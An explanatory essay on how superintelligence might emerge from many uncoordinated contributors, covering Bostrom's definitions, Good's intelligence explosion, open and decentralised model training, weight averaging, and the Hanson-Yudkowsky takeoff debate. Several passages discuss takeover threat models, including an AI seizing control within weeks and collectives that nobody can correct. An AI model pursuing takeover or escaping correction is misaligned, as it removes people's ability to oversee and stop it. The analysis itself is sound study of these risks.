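# Superintelligence from many uncoordinated contributors rather than a single designer

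## What it means for a superintelligence to have no single designer

A superintelligence is a system, or a collective of systems, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all domains. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and on most accounts so is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a human can. People who discuss how a superintelligence might arise usually picture one project, run by a company or a government, that sets out to build one mind and succeeds. But the work of many people, or of many AI systems, could also add up to a superintelligence that nobody designed as a whole.

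### What counts as a superintelligence

How plausible that is depends a good deal on whether a group can count as a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He left open what it would consist of, so a network of computers could qualify as well as a single machine. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, he did not regard them as intellects, and they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

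In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made more room for groups and distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's* Superintelligence, is an emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) running at ten thousand times biological speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, whether or not it is faster at the rest. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, gives the analogy of a mind that surpasses ours as ours surpasses those of other animals, such as chimpanzees.

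The third form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. It improves when someone adds more intellects or organises them better, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts. Bostrom's candidate is the internet together with its users. *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, reports that he treats this as a network of humans that might become superintelligent.

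Today's firms and sciences don't meet this definition, since a collective superintelligence would have to outperform existing systems, including them. They are also slow. The reading group gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large chain store. An employee can step in as fast as any person could, but the company does no extra thinking at that moment. Whatever intelligence it has went into its procedures and incentives beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

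Any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so one that began as an undesigned collective might go on to design a single mind.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, has since given the collective case more prominence, stating that one artificial superintelligence may be a collective of millions of instances acting in parallel. The paper avoids drawing a precise line between individuals and collectives. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to finish the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that size is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation. Bostrom's earlier question of whether a company could be a superintelligence therefore largely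 no longer arises, because a superintelligence must now outperform a company. A collective of AIs can be judged by what it accomplishes, without first settling whether it is one intellect.

### The picture of one machine

The single-project picture owes much to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell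 us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Every stage of this story has a designer. People design the first machine, and ultraintelligent machines design all the later ones. There is also one identifiable machine to be docile, and a group of people for it to be docile to. Without a single machine, it is hard even to state the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In a market, for example, it is unclear which part would tell them, or which people it would tell.

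Good's reasoning has a gap, because people do not design advanced machines alone. Bostrom noted in his 1998 paper that a new chip took about 400 engineers, and that a modern chip factory might cost over $2 billion. A machine that outperforms the cleverest of those engineers would not necessarily outperform all 400 working together. The argument can probably survive this, for instance if the machine's owners run many copies of it, or if we use the higher bar set by Genewein and colleagues. But both changes make the argument depend on a collective again, since the explosion then starts when one machine, or many together, outperforms an industry.

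### Designers and contributors

A designer is a person or organisation that decides what the whole system will be and can change the whole. A contributor is anyone, or any AI system, whose work becomes part of the result but who doesn't decide what the whole will be. Even a single AI model has contributors who are not its designers.

To make a modern model, a company needs code, data and a great deal of computing power. Its engineers write code that defines a large network and a procedure for training it. What the network can do depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers that are set by training and not written by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the program runs the network over a huge body of human-made data, mostly text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error in the network's predictions of what comes next. Several rounds of fine-tuning follow.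 Some use examples of instructions and good answers, while others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever scores well. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. The company then freezes the weights and releases the model, usually with search and other tools attached.

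The people who wrote the training text are contributors, as are the mathematicians behind the training method and the volunteers who maintain the software libraries. Most of them never had this model in mind. The company is the designer because it chose the data and the objective, and it can retrain or withdraw the model. A designer needs authority over the whole model and the practical means to use it, but doesn't need to understand the weights in detail. A company loses this status when it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then alter a copy and nobody can alter them all.

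A system can have many contributors and still have a single designer, as in a project Bostrom described in 1998. A hundred thousand volunteers would each supply computing power by installing a screen saver that let a central computer hand out pieces of work.

### Degrees of coordination

Having no designer is one end of a scale that runs from planned projects, through shared platforms or standards, to work with no common plan. A company laboratory is a planned project because its managers choose the goal, assign the work and can stop it.

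Linux, the free operating-system kernel that runs on a large share of the world's servers, belongs in the middle, though fairly close to the planned end. Thousands of programmers, many of whom work for rival companies, send in changes on their own initiative, and Linus Torvalds and the maintainers who work with him decide which changes go in. They do not decide what anyone builds on top of the kernel, and the licence lets anybody take the code in another direction. Wikipedia is also a shared platform, but a looser one. Its editors have common software and common rules about sources and neutrality, yet nobody hands out the articles and there is no editor-in-chief. (The foundation that runs the servers could still switch them off, so even Wikipedia is not beyond anyone's reach.)

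A market is the usual example of a system with no common plan. Buyers and sellers respond to prices, and nobody decides what the economy produces in total. But traders rely on contract law, a currency and technical standards, so there is no sharp line between having no common plan and having some coordination.

Collectives of AI systems could fall anywhere between fully planned and undesigned. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers may orchestrate some deliberately, while others may emerge from trade in AI services and tools. At the planned extreme, the members are all copies of one base system and share its goal. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that planning could go further with AIs than it has with people. Human organisations need deep hierarchies partly because people can exchange only limited information, whereas an AI chief executive could, fairly literally, talk to every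 employee. If that is right, the largest AI collectives might be more centrally directed than any human institution, and undesigned collectives might be less common than the analogy with human markets suggests. Genewein and colleagues ask which form would arise in which situation, but do not predict which will prevail.

### Two routes and a four-step argument

The work of many contributors can combine without a common designer in two ways. On the cumulative route, one AI system incorporates the contributions of many people, much as one model's weights incorporate text by millions of writers. On the collective route, many AI systems, perhaps working with humans, together do what none of them can do alone. These systems might be AI agents, which use tools and pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. In one version of this route, called patchwork AGI, general capability first appears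 in a network of agents that each lack it.

Human history has followed both the cumulative and the collective route. Genewein and colleagues distinguish cultural evolution, the growing stock of books and tools, from cooperative evolution, the division of labour. In their example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant text available. The texts represent the cumulative route, and the farmers represent the collective one. Each route also contributes to the other. AI systems at work produce software, proofs and papers, and developers can train the next model on them.

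Neither route is alarming in itself. The worry about an undesigned superintelligence needs more than the thought that contributions add up, and it breaks into four steps:

1. Capability can accumulate in one system, or pool across many, without a designer.
2. What accumulates or pools in this way can reach superintelligence.
3. The result acts as one agent.
4. Nobody is then placed to correct it.

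The first step, that a useful system can arise without a designer, is the best supported, at least in a weak form. Nobody designed the price system or the English language, yet both are very useful. The second step, that such a system could become superintelligent, is harder to support because undesigned growth can stop well short of that. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "at least conceivable" that a web-based system with ample computing power, lacking only one crucial ingredient for explosive growth, would rapidly become superintelligent once that ingredient was added. Whoever added it would be one more contributor, with no more control over the whole system than a Wikipedia editor has over the encyclopedia. However, Bostrom's scenario is only weak evidence that this could happen.

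Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems running at once, each orders of magnitude faster than before. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step from AGI to superintelligence, even if no single system is above human level. The argument has some force, but it applies equally to copies that belong to one company. It therefore supports pooling capability as a route to superintelligence without showing that the absence of a single designer matters.

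Step three does not follow from the first two. A market solves allocation problems that none of its participants could solve, yet it has no aims. A fully automated corporation might have aims. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AGI systems could form "group agents", whose beliefs and goals are coherent enough for us to treat each group as one agent.

The fourth step matters most in practice, and it needs its own support. A system that nobody designed may still have a regulator or a platform owner who can cut off access, and a designer may be unable to correct the system they built, which is why Good needed his proviso. Step four also doesn't depend entirely on step three. A financial crash can be very hard to stop even though nobody planned it. If the result never becomes an agent, the danger is more like that of a crash than that of an opponent with a strategy.

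The argument does not depend on whether the result would also be one conscious mind. Bostrom's 1998 definition left open whether a superintelligence has subjective experience. Ability, purpose and experience might not arrive together, but the old idea that the internet might one day "wake up", which Bostrom discusses in his book, makes them easy to confuse because waking suggests all three at once. A collective could outthink every human institution and pursue a single goal without being conscious itself, or while each member has its own experiences and no single subject has them all.

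## How many people's work can end up in one AI system

A small team built Marin 535B-A23B, a language model that finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, largely from ideas that other people had already published. The model has 535 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them at a time. Its makers published their code, data and reasoning as they went, which makes it a good system for tracing other people's contributions.

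### Published research and shared code

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives published sources for at least seven parts of the model. The optimizer, the rule that turns each measured error into changes to the weights, draws on the work of several people. For years most laboratories used Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, a decade before the Marin project began. In 2024 Keller Jordan and others released Muon, which replaces Adam for the large matrices that hold most of a network's weights. Hyperball is a modification that can be applied to either. Marin uses the Muon version of Hyperball for most of its matrices, the Adam version for the output layer, and plain Adam for several smaller parts.

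The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how much AI progress depends on a few big ideas and how much on many smaller parts. In either case, someone has to choose the parts. The Marin team, for example, chose a wide, shallow network of 48 layers. Before the main run, they trained smaller models of four sizes, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion weights, using about 1% of the main run's computing power. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) that these trials revealed abnormal gradients, and that the team then added a penalty term to keep the main run from diverging.

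The Marin project had ten full-time staff at the time of the launch (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing power (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The stock of published ideas grew without a designer, but the model itself had one, even though anyone could follow the work.

### Text by people who never meant to contribute

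The largest group of contributors to a language model is the people who wrote the text it learned from, and they usually don't know they contributed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is as long as about eight million books. Nearly all of it was web text from a public collection called DCLM. Commercial models use much more. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company acknowledges that intellectual property law may protect some of the public material it used, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*.

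A model's developers, not the people who wrote its training text, decide how much each writer's work counts. For the last 14.2 billion tokens of pretraining, Lidin and colleagues switched to a mix they had chosen: about 27% instructions, 20% machine-written web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics, and 25% ordinary web text to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

Accidental contributions also become scarce after pretraining. Feuer (2026) notes in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that some other laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers instead. People post recipes and bug reports for reasons of their own, but few post thousands of tasks with automatic graders attached. As the later stages of training take up more of the computing power, a growing share of what models learn will probably come from material that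 somebody ordered and paid for.

### Strangers who build on released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy and release the result. Most of this happens on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on the site and used the links between them to draw family trees.

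One family tree of models begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from the original. Five of these are fine-tuned versions, and the other thirteen are quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own.

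Models in one family resemble each other more than random pairs do. But two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If changes were rare and random, each would be closer to the parent than to the other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and have a direction, because developers who start from the same model tend to alter the same things without coordinating. Licences drift from restrictive towards permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. Support for many languages narrows to English, and documentation gets shorter, with more of it generated automatically.

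It is less clear that capability accumulates down the tree. Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance in the models' tags, licences and documentation, so their results don't show whether a model several generations down is more capable than its ancestor. A quantised copy normally has no new abilities. Long lines of descent also get limited use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

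IBM chose the recipe for Granite and trained the original, but nobody had to approve the models derived from it, so the family as a whole has no designer or maintainer. A good fine-tuned model stays on its own branch, whereas an improvement to Linux can go into a kernel that everybody shares.

### Averaging weights

Developers can sometimes merge the branches by averaging their weights. *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), a survey, gives the formula as a weighted sum, λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + …, where each W is one model's full set of weights and each λ is that model's share. With two models in equal shares, a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. The merged model is the same size as each original and takes no more compute to run. *Model soups* (2022) applied this to models that researchers had fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different training settings, and the merged model could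 outperform the best individual one.

It is surprising that averaging the weights of different networks ever works. Suppose a tiny network has two units, where the first detects vertical edges and the second detects horizontal ones. Another network does the same job with the two units swapped. Both work, but if we average them weight by weight, we get two identical units that each detect a mix of both kinds of edge. Real networks have thousands of units per layer, and training from a different random start will arrange them differently.

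The condition for success is "linear mode connectivity", which *Self-Soupervision* (2026) defines as follows. Take any point on the straight line between the weights of models A and B. The accuracy there must be at least the corresponding mix of the two models' own accuracies:

acc(λA + (1 − λ)B) ≥ λ·acc(A) + (1 − λ)·acc(B), for every λ from 0 to 1.

If A scores 80% and B scores 90%, the midpoint has to score at least 85%.

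Models that share a pretrained ancestor often meet this condition. Researchers have also found paths between networks with different random starts along which performance holds up, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) recounts that these paths are curved, whereas an average lies on the straight line between the networks. Even models with a shared ancestor can end up too far apart. In the *Model soups* experiments, models trained with a high learning rate ended up far from their common starting point, and a procedure that added models to the average one at a time often rejected them. Models can also be too similar to be worth averaging, a problem that *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) addresses by making them more different. *Self-Soupervision* added a new case, in which four models had trained further with four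 different objectives, but it describes the known cases as few.

So strangers can pool their improvements without ever having met, provided they all started from the same released model. Whoever pretrained that model set the terms for everyone, and someone still has to select the ingredients and test the result. Simple averaging would not combine two models that rival companies trained from scratch. (It is also a different thing from merging two minds, in the sense of two subjects of experience becoming one.)

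### Training over the internet

Pretraining usually happens in one organisation's data centre. Some projects try to share this step too, but the main obstacle is the speed of ordinary internet connections.

A model with 70 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending that much data over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 3.1 hours. In conventional training, the processors exchange an update of roughly this size after every step. Covenant-72B, which was trained on eight million books' worth of text, took more than 110,000 steps. At 3.1 hours per step, the transfers alone would have taken about 39 years.

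Participants therefore synchronise rarely and compress what they send. In the Covenant run, each participant held a complete copy of the model and trained it for 30 steps on its own share of the data, which took 20 minutes. It then calculated how much each weight had changed and sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, making it about 146 times smaller. The participant added most of what it had not sent to the next update, so small changes were mostly delayed rather than lost. Every participant then downloaded the accepted updates, averaged them and applied the result, which kept all the copies identical.

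Lidin and colleagues report that, over connections of at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, each exchange took 70 seconds, which left the processors busy 94.5% of the time. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because an update of this kind is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading seventeen of them at 500 megabits per second would take nearly nine minutes. The real connections were probably faster, though even nine minutes in every half-hour would not have ruined the run.

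Anyone could join without approval, and at least 70 participants did. On average, about 24 submitted updates in each round, and a program called Gauntlet accepted about 17. Gauntlet tested updates on small samples of text to see whether they reduced the model's errors. It penalised any participant whose update helped more on random text than on the text it was supposed to have trained on, since that suggested copying. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are data-centre hardware. The system rewarded contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

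Covenant AI, the company behind the run, chose the architecture, the training text and the program that evaluated the updates. It also made adjustments during training. When fewer participants joined than planned, it held the learning rate steady for a while to extend the schedule, and when progress stalled late in training, it cut the size of the shared updates by about a third. The participants decided whether to take part and how much hardware to contribute.

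Pluralis Research came closer to the volunteer ideal with Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (2026). Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Each machine held only one stage of the model, so no participant ever had all the weights. Nobody can therefore retrain the whole model alone, which is part of what makes someone a designer. But the model and its training text were already fixed when the contributors joined.

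Covenant-72B seems to be the largest completed run with open participation. The first such run, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), produced a model of only 1.2 billion weights less than a year earlier. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims a larger decentralised model, with 107 billion weights, from July 2025, but it bases this claim on the model's size and the slow connections between machines, not on who was free to join. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between where training happens and who controls it, since a large company that spreads one run over several of its own sites still controls all of it.

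A better test of doing without a designer may be coming. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a governance dispute, according to Own Your Mind's podcast page *Templar's Exit*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) then described a plan for a much larger run on the same part of the network, and called it a bet that the incentive system matters more than the people who built it. Neither source is strong, and the larger run was still only planned.

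### How far behind the shared runs are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that processors do. This matches the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. The table compares this figure with the planned total that Huxiu reports for Marin and with Epoch AI's estimates for two company models.

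| Model | Who supplied the computing power | Training computation (FLOP) | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, open to anyone | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.05 |
| Covenant-72B | at least 70 participants, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | one foundation | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | one company | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| Grok 4 | one company | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 |

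Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so the gap to today's frontier may be larger. Covenant-72B's results also look dated. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6%. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024.

However, shared training is growing faster than frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in shared runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends held, shared runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade. Finding enough people with enough hardware is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 ×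 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is forty times the computation used for the Covenant run but a twenty-fifth of that used for Grok 4. Bitcoin, whose participants earn money, has attracted hardware worth about $30 billion, enough in principle for a frontier run. Spreading the work out also makes training less efficient. When eight participants synchronise only rarely, they get the results that a central run would get with a third less computation, and the loss grows with the number of participants.

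### AI systems as contributors

Some of the contributors are now AI systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate the change. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that the typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that the company thinks lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

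Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work, so Claude is a contributor and the company remains the designer. But review will probably become less thorough if each engineer has to approve eight times as much code.

 

A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), found that AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. According to Anthropic, coding agents now work on over twice as large a proportion of the projects on GitHub as they did in late 2025. Some of this code will end up in the libraries that AI developers use. AI systems also write training data for one another. Thinking Machines Lab generated part of Inkling's data with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The software company Cursor also built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot contributed to two systems it did not design.

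### Money and the open-weight lag

Few organisations can afford to put these contributions together. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained an open-weight model on 2,048 processors for 33 days. This cost about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital it had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Grok 4 probably took far more computation. Even the open projects depend on a few backers. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* names the chipmaker Nvidia as one of the largest investors in open-weight companies, and the foundation that gave Marin its computing power is named after Nvidia's chief executive. On this view, uncoordinated contributors supply only the raw material for a capable system, and a few rich organisations decide what to make of it.

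The best reply is that models trained with far less computing power can be almost as capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scores 146.5. DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated training computation was less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise credits efficiency for DeepSeek staying close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks.

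In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average from 2023 to October 2025 was three months. For each day, its researchers took the top open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The current lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

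Four months is probably too low an estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months as of October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter, points out another weakness of the standard tests, which run models in a very simple set-up, without the software that their developers trained them to work with.

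A short lag answers only part of the objection, because most leading open-weight models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, each of which designed its own. Snowball, a smaller Marin model, is a better guide for a project that also publishes its data and methods. Feuer places it nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Still, a company that reaches a new level of general ability soon loses control of it, because within perhaps four to eight months strangers can download a model that is roughly as capable.

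## Few breakthroughs or many small steps, and what messy development implies

A head start of four to eight months is worth little if AI improves gradually, because rivals soon catch up, but a great deal if one company's system could go from useful to unstoppable in a few weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which of these to expect on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. The book that collects their posts is 730 pages long (Häggström, 2013). Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a live debate in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014.

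### The 2008 debate

In Yudkowsky's scenario, one project's AI sets off Good's intelligence explosion, and within weeks or even hours the resulting AI can take over the world. Yudkowsky added reasons to expect the explosion to be fast and to happen inside one project while the rest of the world hardly changed.

One reason was that he thought intelligence depends on a few deep insights, so a small team that found them could overtake much larger competitors. Another was feedback. Suppose human engineers improve an AI at a constant rate m, so that its ability after time t is y = m·t. If the AI takes over the engineering and works faster the better it gets, the equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, and ability grows like compound interest, in proportion to e^(m·t). Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when, in words that *Hard Takeoff* quotes, "the AI understands how to do AI theory". He thought progress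 would then either fizzle out, because each improvement yielded too little to bring about the next, or explode, since a smooth middle course would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

The middle course between a fizzle and an explosion may be wider than he thought. Suppose ability, y, follows the slightly more general equation dy/dt = m·y^p. If p is 2, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, which in practice means that it grows until something else stops it. If p is between 0 and 1, ability grows steadily. When p is ½, for example, it eventually grows with the square of time. Exponential growth, where p is 1, need not be sudden either, since the time ability takes to double depends on m and could be ten years or an afternoon.

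Yudkowsky also argued, without appealing to self-improvement, that a few crucial changes can make an enormous difference. The genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are fairly small, and humans cannot redesign their own brains, yet only humans have cities.

Hanson compared AI to farming and industry. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected many people to invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention making others possible. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and no single workshop dominated the Industrial Revolution. In Hanson's view, being intelligent mostly means having many useful tools and pieces of knowledge. No team can produce them all, so teams that share or trade theirs should beat a team that works alone. (One of his posts in his book with Yudkowsky is titled "Shared AI Wins".)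 He described history as a series of growth modes, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, and thought the next could be very fast. But he expected much of the economy to speed up together.

So Yudkowsky's story has a designer, at least until the AI takes over the designing, while Hanson's has only contributors.

### Lumpiness

In later posts Hanson described the disagreement as being about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If progress is lumpy, he wrote in a passage that Rice quotes, a team that finds a big lump "might jump way ahead of the other teams". He doubts that progress is lumpy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points to research on innovation, which finds many small advances and only occasionally a bigger one, and to citation counts, which in his view do not show lumpy progress in any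 academic field. In a 2022 post, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he added that a runaway project would require "quite unusual lumpiness" by historical standards, and that machine-learning systems at the time seemed similar in ability.

Rice asks whether citations are evenly distributed, since a few papers receive a large share of them and most receive hardly any. Hanson may only mean that AI is no lumpier than other fields. If so, ordinary lumpiness might still be enough for one project to get far ahead of the others.

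By 2023 Hanson was arguing that a runaway project needs three rare things at once: a very lumpy advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a secret that one project keeps for a long time. If each were true of one technology in ten, and the three were independent, they would coincide in one case in a thousand. A commenter in *What are reasonable AI fears* replies that they are not independent, because an AI that could improve itself would probably be both a lumpy advance and a broadly useful one, and would give its owners a strong reason to keep it secret. The true figure could therefore be much higher.

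### Christiano and Chollet

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defends gradual progress differently. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the economy and warfare. The incredibly intelligent one would then arrive in a world full of systems nearly as good.

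Paul Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with explosive growth. He argues that "slower takeoff means faster progress", because AI would have changed more of the world before superintelligence arrives. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a slow takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still too steep to ski safely. In the forecast it reviews, Tom Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

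Chimpanzees are a difficulty for Christiano, because their brains are only slightly worse than ours but they have nothing close to human civilisation. He answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful. This is a good answer as long as developers can tell, at each stage, which changes will prove useful later. Christiano also wanted to compare the two men's forecasts of everyday events, but he conceded that they might not find any they disagreed about.

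François Chollet, who wrote the software library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*) that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He thinks most human intelligence is outside the brain, in civilisation, and that this larger system has been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion. Mind Matters (2018) also quotes his empirical argument that none of the billions of human brains that have come and gone has designed an intelligence greater than its own.

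That record shows what individuals can do in a lifetime, but it is little evidence of what an AI laboratory can do, since a laboratory uses other people's mathematics, chips and text, as Chollet would expect. If it is civilisation that improves itself, AI systems that join it as researchers could speed up that improvement. Chollet's view therefore counts much more against superintelligence from a mind working alone than against superintelligence from many contributors.

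In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's complaint that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. He wrote that this was "A good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee." A chimpanzee raised in a human home has the same books within reach as the children but never learns to read them, so ability doesn't depend on surroundings alone.

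### Where algorithmic progress came from

The computing power an idea saves is a more direct measure than its citation count of how much it adds to what AI can do.

Early evidence of this kind favoured Hanson. In 2013 Katja Grace studied chess, go, physics simulations and two families of mathematical problems, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over the years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes these results along with Grace's warning that they are optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. Smooth progress can also end, and MIRI's page records that by 2017 Yudkowsky could point to go programs, which had recently improved very quickly without any self-improvement.

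For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced computation by a factor of less than two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, the total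 was about 76, far below 22,000.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

Here L is the model's error, 1.9 is the part no model can remove, C is the computation used, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for 2017-style Transformers. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. Its disadvantage grows as C^0.33, or roughly tenfold for every thousandfold increase in C.

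At the scale of 2023, the curves imply a 3,360-fold total saving. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where Transformers account for 72% of the progress and the two changes together for 88%. Even if small tweaks made up all the rest of Ho's factor of 22,000, the two changes would still account for a little over 70%.

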